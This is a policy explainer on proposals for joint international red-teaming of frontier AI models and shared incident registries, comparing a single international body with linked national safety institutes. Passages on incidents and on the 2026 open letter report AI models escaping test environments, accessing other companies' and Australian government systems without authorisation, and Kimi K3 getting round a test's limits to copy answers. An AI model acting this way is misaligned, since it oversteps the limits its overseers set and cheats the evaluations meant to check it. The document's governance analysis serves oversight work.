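# A "Geneva for AI": proposals for joint international red-teaming and shared incident databases

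## Joint red-teaming, incident databases and the Geneva idea

"Geneva for AI" is a loose label for proposals that states jointly test the most advanced AI models and keep a shared record of those models' failures. The states would do this on neutral ground, using methods agreed in advance. The label seems to have no founding document or single author. Since 2023, governments, scientists, research institutes and a Swiss member of parliament have proposed parts of the idea, but they disagree on how far it should go. Some want a new international body, some want existing national testers to work together, and others would leave testing to each country and add only a direct line for governments to warn one another.

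### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's o1 was one in late 2024 but no longer is. The cutoff is not always public. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that a US executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".

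*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find weaknesses and fix them. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes red-teaming as traditionally a job for a company's own security engineers, but it has since spread well beyond them. In late 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a pilot exercise whose online qualifying round was open to any US resident aged eighteen or over; *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as a capture-the-flag contest built around scenarios. Participants in the discussion behind RAND's *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* warned that red-teaming is a tool for finding risks, not governing them. They also warned that people use the term loosely. Two states could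 therefore agree to "red-team together" but have different exercises in mind.

An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The UK and the US announced the first two at a British-hosted summit in November 2023 (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). A year later, the British institute had about 60 technical staff and had run more than 16 evaluations, including pre-release tests of o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Red-teaming AI systems in government* (Kaufmann, 2024). The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

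An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorisation. For example, Cybersecurity Dive reported that in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments on their own and hacked other companies. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. It would have been a near miss if engineers had found and closed the gap in one of those test environments before a model went through. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that no threshold for international escalation will work in practice until it is clear what counts as an incident across every kind of AI risk, and who holds which data at each stage.

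An *incident database* is a structured record of incidents and near misses that others can learn from. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* names the AI Incident Database among the main existing ones. The Federation of American Scientists points out that databases like this one and that of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) collect mainly incidents the media have already reported, which are probably a small fraction of all incidents. Near misses inside a laboratory rarely make the news, so a database would need reports from developers to capture them.

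A *confidence-building measure* is a step, short of a treaty, that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other. The standard example is the direct line between capitals for use in a nuclear crisis. Lawfare traces the renewed interest in such measures to a period when treaties have become politically hard to make and keep.

### What "Geneva" stands for

In these proposals, "Geneva" mostly stands for neutral ground. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) gathered views from a roundtable and 55 written submissions, and neutrality and the power to convene were among the Swiss strengths mentioned most often. (The organisers had asked people to name Switzerland's strengths, so the praise isn't surprising.) A few respondents distinguished neutrality, a diplomatic posture, from "structural credibility", which a country earns through durable institutions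 such as its financial regulator. The distinction matters a good deal for joint testing, because a neutral host can bring two rivals together, but whether either of them believes the test result depends on the record of whoever ran the test.

The name also recalls a sequence in which technical experts meet before diplomats negotiate. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could detect secret nuclear tests, and negotiators took up a test ban there that autumn. In a looser version for AI, Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run an unofficial expert dialogue, known as "track II". Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the dialogue with exploring issues before the two governments had fully developed their positions, though Brookings is assessing its own work. Official talks have been more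 limited. American and Chinese delegations discussed AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) confirms, but The Decoder's *US and China to hold AI safety talks* made clear that technical cooperation was not the aim.

Many technical agencies are also based in Geneva, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets telecoms standards, and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Anyone who wants shared test methods would find professional standards writers there.

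The phrase "Geneva for AI" does not refer to the Geneva Conventions, which are treaties on the treatment of people in war, and it is easy to confuse with two similar phrases. A "CERN for AI" would be a joint research laboratory, modelled on the particle-physics centre outside Geneva. An "IAEA for AI" would be a standing agency with inspectors, modelled on the nuclear watchdog in Vienna. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, comes closest to claiming the Geneva idea outright, in inside-it.ch's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*. He wants Geneva to become for critical AI systems what Basel is for large banks, the place where the world negotiates rules for the biggest risks. He assigns the testing to Switzerland's national test institute for cybersecurity and treats a decentralised "AI CERN" as a further project. Such comparisons deserve some suspicion because, as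 a Carnegie Endowment working paper (2024) observed, people have listed many institutional models for AI but have seldom examined whether any of them fits.

### Where the two ideas come from

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) lists shared incident records and joint red-teaming alongside crisis hotlines, published documentation of models, watermarks, table-top exercises and shared evaluation data. The paper, published in August 2023, is the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

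They argue that states dislike security agreements that expose their capabilities, and won't limit themselves without assurance that adversaries will do likewise. But they see making a model safer and making it more capable as separate lines of research, so rivals could share their safety research and keep their capabilities research to themselves. They think voluntary measures suit this situation because they need fewer parties than a treaty, can start small, and are easy to change or drop.

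The separation is the weak point. Shoker and colleagues say in the proceedings that red-teaming a model often means discovering what it can do, unlike looking for holes in ordinary software. A successful joint exercise would therefore reveal some of what states most want to hide.

The participants suggested a database of international security incidents caused by AI models, perhaps focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviours. They left open which behaviours would qualify, why anyone would join, and how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries handle the last problem with anonymised data, trusted third parties and confidentiality agreements. The participants thought that coordinating the collection might require a multilateral body modelled on the computer emergency response teams that already deal with cyberattacks.

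Red-teaming had two precedents: a public test of several companies' models at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, and Locked Shields, an annual exercise hosted by a NATO cyber centre, which drew more than two thousand experts from thirty-two countries in 2022. Neither brought rivals together. The proceedings propose a host that might, UNIDIR in Geneva, which would run a red-teaming exercise linked to UN talks on autonomous weapons. They also acknowledge that even a simulation can be hard to organise where trust is low, and note that the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

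Outsiders have trouble verifying the documentation that developers publish, and an adversary may have reasons to overstate or understate what its models can do. Joint red-teaming would provide a partial check. Together with incident reports, it would also give governments evidence about risk, without which they may see no reason to use the hotline. The design is sensible but one-sided, since the named authors came from American and British companies, universities and think tanks. None listed a Chinese affiliation, though some participants stayed anonymous.

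A month before those proceedings appeared, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, proposed a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which informs governments and leaves policy to them. In the version that MIT Sloan published, the first task they set the observatory was a standardised global database of incidents.

Hadrien Pouget, then an associate fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that opening red-teaming to other countries could be a "compelling first step" towards more formal governance. In the UCLouvain abstract for *Red-teaming as an avenue for international cooperation on AI*, he noted that developers already red-team their models and that seven leading laboratories had included the practice in voluntary commitments they made with the White House. He argued that a joint exercise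 would give participants a shared sense of the risks and benefits, and somewhere to develop and share good practice. He acknowledged that public and private interests complicate any such project and that it could take many forms, but he didn't choose one in the abstract.

His later work instead makes a shared, science-based picture of the problem the first step. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recommend dividing the work. A UN process with deep involvement from member states would produce broad periodic reports, and a separate body would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. They feared that a purely technical UN process might dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every state.

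By 2026, proposals routinely combined testing with incident reporting. In July, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched a report in Geneva calling for tests before deployment and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call for mandatory testing and shared reports of serious incidents. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported 22 endorsements, none from the United States, China, Britain or France.

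### Where states could take the proposals up

The widest forum is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies and researchers. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended, which is probably a more accurate account of who came.

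On the second day, Costa Rica offered a modest version of the Geneva idea. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, its representative, who co-chaired the session, proposed "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 meeting: shared terms, comparable risk classes, compatible incident reporting and evaluation methods that work in many languages. Mutual recognition of tests would come later. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, likewise said the goal was to build bridges between different approaches rather than merge them.

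A joint test depends on only a few governments. According to the same co-chair, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. The United States took part in the Dialogue at working level, and its speaker stressed adoption and economic growth. China was more active on testing. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese state research academy used the ITU's summit in Geneva that same week to launch an initiative to pool evaluation capabilities and benchmarks across countries. China is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and 29 countries have signed the founding agreement.

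The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while its companion, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a three-year mandate. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and on 3 March they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, according to the United Nations. At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), on 1 July, Secretary-General António Guterres presented the panel as the first global and fully independent scientific body for closing gaps in knowledge about AI. The panel published its preliminary report the same day. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, saying that these would politicise the evidence. This is fairly close to the arrangement that Pouget and colleagues advised against, although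 the Dialogue gives governments a place to respond. The panel could tell states what joint tests and incident records have found, but it is unlikely to organise the tests or the records itself, because it describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political.

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is the fifth in the series that began in Britain in 2023. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, is leading the preparations. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the federal budget for the summit at nearly 6 million francs.

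Whether the summit will deal with testing at all is still open. Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, wants to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation, with minimal regulation. Members of all six groups in the lower house said being a good host isn't enough, and asked the government to focus the summit on global AI risks and work towards results that others can verify. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports this demand and adds that Switzerland is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI, not heads of state. Andrey writes that the government has since moved to accept the motion. Contributors to the consultation by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace also wanted practical results, mostly audit templates, literacy programmes and tools for small firms. Many asked for compatible approaches to safety evaluation, which is a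 much more modest goal than red-teaming a frontier model together.

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. It could raise the subject there with both the United States and China, in a much smaller group than the UN, and draw on the experience of its own institute.

### Three views and four questions

Some people want a single international body. Around 400 scientists called for one in an open letter, which Report covered in October in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would set standards for containment (the barriers that keep a model from reaching outside systems) and maintain a registry of significant security incidents. Others would link the national institutes, which already have an International Network, and let each stay answerable to its own government. Still others would keep testing under national control and add an alert channel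 for the gravest incidents, most obviously between Washington and Beijing.

The disagreement comes down to four questions. Can states test each other's models without losing secrets? Can participants who didn't run a test rely on its results? Will developers and governments report incidents, and will the reports lead to fixes? Do shared findings change what governments agree to? An international body that also had authority over testing would need reasonably good answers to all four. Linked institutes can be useful even if shared findings do little to change what governments agree to, because better tests still help each member. An alert channel only needs governments to report the worst incidents quickly.

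## The case for one international body

The latest call for a single body is fairly modest. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, dated 13 October 2026, makes three recommendations, of which only one applies immediately. It is that organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them much more tightly, starting by airgapping them (disconnecting them from the internet). The other two require a new international body. In consultation with governments and experts in AI and cybersecurity, it would standardise the safeguards under which a model could have more access than an airgap allows. It would also record and track containment failures. Security incidents involving such a failure "must be reported to the body and eventually made public".

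The airgap is a temporary measure. A model with no network connection can't do much of the work people want from it, so somebody has to decide which safeguards are good enough to let it back online. The signatories want that decision to follow common standards.

Press accounts made the proposal sound bigger than it is. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) uses the word "regulator", which the signatories avoid. They don't ask for a power to license, inspect or fine anyone. They also don't ask the body to test models, so joint red-teaming would have to be added to the plan. Several news reports wrongly said that the signatories would limit reporting to "significant" incidents.

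The signatories want a common record so that developers can learn from one another's failures. Toby Walsh, a signatory and the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, compared the body to independent air-accident investigation, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. Every airline can use what investigators learn from one crash.

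The failures also cross borders. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) lists breaches by models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and one by Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 got round the limits of a test environment and copied answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported that models from American firms also gained unauthorised access to Australian government sites. A registry in Washington would probably miss some of the Chinese cases, one in Beijing would miss most of the American ones, and neither government would have much reason to trust the other's registry.

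Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the recent breaches mainly reflect engineering failures and are not in themselves evidence of existential risk, according to Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). This objection to the registry is weaker than it looks, because the signatories also write that the incidents can be seen as a lapse in ordinary cybersecurity, and air-accident investigators spend much of their time on engineering failures.

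The list had 406 signatories when Arab 48 reported on it and 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom. Many signatories work on computer security, and one, Haixin Duan, is at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Such broad support is unusual, but it does not commit any government to anything.

### Earlier versions

The idea of one body is older than the breaches. Its supporters have disagreed mostly about how much power to give it.

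In October 2023 a group including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it would have assessed evidence gathered by others. It would have had no laboratory and no authority over developers. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does much of this assessment.

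In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. It would be a general treaty on common aims, to which states could add protocols on particular problems. A protocol on incident reporting would fit easily. Governments could sign the treaty before settling the details, which makes it attractive, but they might then never settle them. On climate change, the first protocol with binding targets came five years after the 1992 framework convention.

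The Venice statement of September 2024 gives more detail on what governments would do. It came from the third International Dialogue on AI Safety, part of a series for Chinese and Western scientists. Participants included Bengio, Hinton, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' summary, describes agreements under which national AI safety authorities would meet and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response) and preparing contingency plans. Each authority would require developers to make a high-confidence safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before deploying a model above a certain capability level. Independent auditors would check these assurances. Participants also wanted research into methods for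 verifying safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states.

The full Venice statement adds an international body to bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of these measures. Most of the work would still be done nationally, so the proposal is similar to the plan for linking national institutes. The October letter covers a narrower subject than the Venice statement but calls for reports to go directly to a central body.

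Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on AI policy, published the most developed proposal for an "IAEA for AI" in 2025. In his scheme, countries would regulate frontier models at home, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their regimes. A separate agreement would stop countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. Neither the October letter nor the Venice summary includes such an incentive, so Belfield's agency would have much more leverage.

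*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, goes much further. It proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. The agreement needs inspectors because it prohibits those advances. The October letter contains no prohibition, so treating the two as versions of one plan would overstate what the 400 scientists endorsed.

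At least one government has shown interest. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has suggested an international "technology stability board", and discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts in September, according to Arab 48. Riehl describes it as a body that would regulate testing, evaluation and release, and include a mechanism for reporting incidents. If Riehl's description is right, the board would have more power than the scientists asked for. If it started in the G7, it would begin without China.

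### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded an actual organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Its founding agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. After 29 founding states signed on 16 July 2026, eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 states had signed. China was the first to approve the agreement domestically, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), which described the organisation as still preparing to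 become fully operational.

It is not quite clear when the agreement takes effect. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026, but also gives that date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it may apply only to Russia. The members have already held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

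WAICO's stated functions have little to do with testing. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: building members' capacity to use AI, matching supply with demand for AI projects, and supporting the UN's role. RCC, a telecoms body of mostly post-Soviet states, adds common technical standards, interoperability and support for open-source software. Neither account mentions red-teaming or an incident registry. WAICO's decision-making Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so members could add these functions later.

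Membership would still be a problem. SESEC's list of 37 members includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, Japan or any European Union country. SESEC also observes that most members have limited technological capabilities. If WAICO started testing frontier models, China would supply nearly all the models and most of the expertise, and the other members would have trouble checking its work.

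Some lawyers want a stronger body. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, starts from China's 2025 proposal and argues, by analogy with the IAEA, for a treaty body that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The functions that SESEC and RCC list are much more limited.

### What a standing body would consist of

None of these proposals amounts to a full organisational plan. The gaps are easiest to see from older agencies, which had to fill them.

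A treaty would give the body a secure legal basis, regular dues and immunity for its staff, but every member would have to approve it at home. A foundation would be easier to set up. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in Geneva in 2002 as a foundation under Swiss law, with governments, donors and outside experts involved from the start. An AI registry could begin the same way and acquire a treaty later. But a foundation couldn't oblige anyone to report, and the signatories of the October letter say reporting must happen.

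The choice of board matters more than the choice of members. Any state might join, but only a handful have frontier developers. The IAEA faced a similar imbalance in the 1950s. Its board has 35 seats, some of which go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the rest for regional balance. An AI body could copy this structure almost unchanged. The United States and China would always have seats, and countries whose hospitals or power grids might suffer from a runaway model would also have a vote.

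A technical secretariat of engineers, test designers and incident analysts would work under the board. The letter's programme requires two groups of staff, one to write containment standards and one to investigate failures. They would need enough expertise to challenge a developer's own engineers, but frontier laboratories pay far more than any international agency does. Secondments from national institutes would help, although they are temporary and governments would worry about what information the engineers took home.

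Joint red-teaming would also require a test facility, which the letter does not mention. To follow the letter's own advice, the facility would have to start with no internet connection. Kimi K3 is a warning because, according to InfoCom, the environment it got round used the testing framework of Britain's AI Security Institute. A central facility would also hold or have access to several rivals' most valuable models at once, which would attract intelligence services. The IAEA divides the work between its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and a network of laboratories in member states. An AI body could likewise write the test plan and let national institutes run it, provided that something like the proficiency tests ordinary laboratories use showed that their results were comparable.

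The registry is the best-defined part of the proposal because the letter limits it to containment failures. Whether a model reached a system outside the limits set for it is usually a question of fact. This narrow scope would leave out a lot of harm, including deepfakes, biased decisions and criminal misuse, but it avoids years of argument over what counts as an AI incident. The registry should cover escapes that did no damage, since they offer lessons without the harm.

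Confidentiality is a harder problem because a useful report explains how the model got out, which may help others repeat the escape or advertise what the model can do. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run a reporting system for nuclear power plants in which detailed reports go to regulators and operators in participating countries but are not published. The October signatories want reports to be published eventually. The two approaches are compatible if the secretariat and other developers receive the details quickly and the public receives an edited account once the weakness is fixed.

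An international registry also needs a rule for who decides when reports become public. If the reporting state or company can veto publication, the registry will mostly contain incidents that embarrass no one. A fixed publication date with limited exceptions would work better. The IAEA has a softer rule for its reviews of nuclear plants, whose reports become public after 90 days unless the host state asks otherwise, and many hosts don't. An AI body might let its director publish a summary, which the board could delay only by vote.

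Member states would most naturally fund the body in proportion to their wealth, as they do the UN. This lets the largest contributor gain influence by paying late. A levy on frontier developers would spread that risk, but it would make the body depend on the companies it investigates.

### Size, and what the IAEA can teach

The agencies that people cite as models differ greatly in size. In the mid-2020s the IAEA had about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of over €400 million a year, much of it for work unrelated to weapons, such as cancer treatment and crop research. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to chemical plants, had about 500 staff and €80 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year.

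One country's AI tester already costs almost as much as the OPCW, the international chemical weapons inspectorate. Testing frontier models is expensive because of salaries and computing power, so a world body that ran its own tests would probably need a budget well above the OPCW's. A body that only wrote standards and kept the registry could be much smaller, perhaps a few dozen people. The October letter's proposals would be fairly cheap to carry out, unlike a full "IAEA for AI".

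The IAEA does two jobs, and its safety work is a much better model for AI than the other. This work is largely voluntary. The agency publishes safety standards, which governments can write into their own law, and sends teams of foreign experts to review plants and regulators at the host's invitation. At a nuclear plant, the team compares what it finds with the standards, writes recommendations and returns about 18 months later to see what has changed. An AI version could visit a developer's test environment, look for gaps in the containment and return to check the repairs. The visitors would need the network diagrams and permission to attack the barriers, which is considerably easier to ask of a company than access to the model's weights, which they wouldn't need.

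The IAEA's other job, safeguards, is to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Most states have accepted this by treaty. Inspectors weigh uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the operator's accounts. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as the quantity at which it can no longer exclude a bomb. This system depends on the material being physical, since plutonium is hard to make and removing some leaves less behind. But someone can copy a model's weights without changing the original. AI also has no equivalent of the eight-kilogram threshold, because the same model can become more dangerous with further training or better tools.

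Belfield treats chips as AI's counterpart to nuclear material, and Scher and colleagues also rely on tracking them. Chips are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and large data centres are hard to hide. Counting chips helps estimate how much computing power a country could use for a training run. It doesn't show whether a finished model will break out of a test environment, which is the October letter's concern. The IAEA's safety work is therefore a better precedent for joint testing and incident records than its safeguards work, which becomes relevant only if states agree to limit what anyone may build.

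### Too slow, too empty, too weak

Critics of a standing body expect it to arrive too late. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and it came into existence in July 1957, whereas frontier models change within months. The letter's supporters can partly answer this objection, because the letter recommends airgapping before it recommends the body, and airgapping can start without it. WAICO took about a year from proposal to signature, although its members agreed to very little that would constrain them.

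Chernobyl is a better precedent for speed. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and a convention obliging states to give early notice of nuclear accidents was in force by the end of October. Governments could move this quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and could host the talks. The episode supports building a small body now, before an accident creates demand for it, but gives no reason to expect that a large new body could be built in six months.

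The absence of the leading states is a more serious difficulty. The Trump administration opposes binding regulation that might hinder innovation and prefers a voluntary code, as NDTV reported. There is little enthusiasm in Brussels either. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said days before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. A registry that most American developers ignored would lack most of the cases that prompted the letter.

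According to Arab 48, Walsh replies that states can cooperate on reporting without all applying the same rules. Washington could reject an international regulator and still let its companies file reports. The IAEA is also a somewhat encouraging precedent, since China joined only in 1984. But the United States and the Soviet Union were members from the beginning, and the agency would have amounted to very little without them.

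An international body could start with reports from the countries where the victims are. Australia, for example, could report an intrusion into its own government's sites regardless of what American law required of the developer. Such reports could supplement those from developers but not replace them, because victims don't notice every intrusion. According to InfoCom, two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it from Anthropic.

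The IAEA's supporters also have to concede that its enforcement power is limited. The agency can find a state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. But inspectors had found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts more than a decade earlier, and other governments had used that warning. An incident registry could be useful in the same way, even with no power to punish, because buyers, insurers and national regulators could see which developers keep having the same accident.

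Enforcing global standards with more than publicity requires something to withhold from those who don't comply. The Venice statement suggests making market access depend on compliance. A large market such as the EU could do this without Washington's consent if it stopped believing it needed that consent. Belfield proposes withholding chips, which would be a stronger threat. But the United States and a few allies control most of the supply, so it would work only if the United States had already joined. It would also make China harder to recruit, because joining an agency that enforced its rules through American export restrictions on advanced semiconductors would mean endorsing those restrictions. Xi Jinping criticised them at the July conference where he presented WAICO, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

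## The case for linking national institutes

Countries could get much of what a central body offers by making the work of their existing testing institutes compatible. Each institute would keep its own staff, budget and minister. The institutes would share test methods, a format for reporting results and a set of categories for incidents, so that an engineer in Nairobi could use a result from Tokyo without guessing how the testers got it. None of this requires a treaty, and part of it already exists.

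### The International Network

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to connect their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair. In December 2025 the members, whose joint work can fairly be described as measurement, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

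The Network has no treaty behind it and no power over developers or its own members. It works more like a group of laboratories than an international organisation. Members agree on joint statements, and those interested in a particular test volunteer for it. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain on whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, and Australia contributed by drawing on researchers from a public research agency, a university and three smaller organisations. A country can therefore take part without a large institute of its own.

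The Network publishes reports on such exercises, with lessons for the next one, and joint statements on how to assess risk. These publications are mostly about how to test, and none gives a collective verdict on whether a model is safe enough to release.

The United States is the only founding member missing from Australia's list of participants. It helped lead the Network's first joint exercise in 2024, under the previous administration, and remained a member when the Network changed its name. China has never been a member, and in early 2025 it set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. These two countries produce most of the notable AI models, so the Network's most active members build very few of the models that most need testing.

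The Network received its clearest political backing on 9 November 2026, when six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories recognise that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable and easier for countries in different regions to obtain. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. The repository's value will depend largely on who decides what is sensitive, because it could easily fill up with protocols and contain few of the results that another government would want.

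The signatories of the Paris Declaration leave oversight with national authorities, as supporters of linked institutes would wish. They commit to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and the word "recognized" could allow one country to adopt another's standards. But the commitments are weak. Government.nl classifies the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) as a diplomatic statement, and the French presidency specified no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

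The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that the leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary also attended the meeting, but their governments were not among the six. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the Chinese government, Google and Meta were also missing from the initial list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the institutes have a commitment from some American developers but not from the US government. The declaration remains open to other signatories.

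### How much the rules already agree

The Strategic Foresight Group thinks national AI rules are already converging. Its July report, *The Essential Convergence*, finds that the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are adopting complementary approaches to four extreme risks: offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation of information, and loss of human control. The group sees common ground in testing before deployment, protecting model weights and reporting incidents, so it proposes a compact on minimum safeguards and rejects a central regulator. This account draws on *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, a summary by ICT4Peace, which helped launch the report.

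A comparison of two frameworks for advanced AI offers some independent support for this. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the UN Dialogue in July that officials had compared a framework from the G7's Hiroshima process with one from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. According to the UN transcript, they found some gaps but many more common points, and social or cultural differences explained most of the gaps. The Hiroshima code is voluntary and fairly general, though, which makes it easier to match than a test procedure.

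Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, described a harder case in the same session. His company has to comply with many countries' rules and tried using an AI model to match them up. The results looked good until staff got to the details. Under one international standard, he said, "transparency" meant that a developer could explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping system logs and other evidence. He concluded that someone has to match the rules requirement by requirement.

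Test results are also hard to compare when institutes use different methods. Two institutes may each report that a model refused 95% of dangerous requests, but if one made each request once and the other spent a week rephrasing it, the second result is far more reassuring. The convergence that the Strategic Foresight Group describes is real enough to make negotiations easier, but it mostly concerns which subjects governments regulate, whereas institutes need to agree on how testers do their work.

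Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability" to secure just enough of that agreement. Its representative told the Dialogue that the world has enough AI principles and needs a common way to prove that people are applying them. She wanted each country to introduce the shared terms, tests and incident reports as its capacity allowed. She opposed making every country adopt the same rules but warned against using national context as an excuse for systems that can't exchange evidence.

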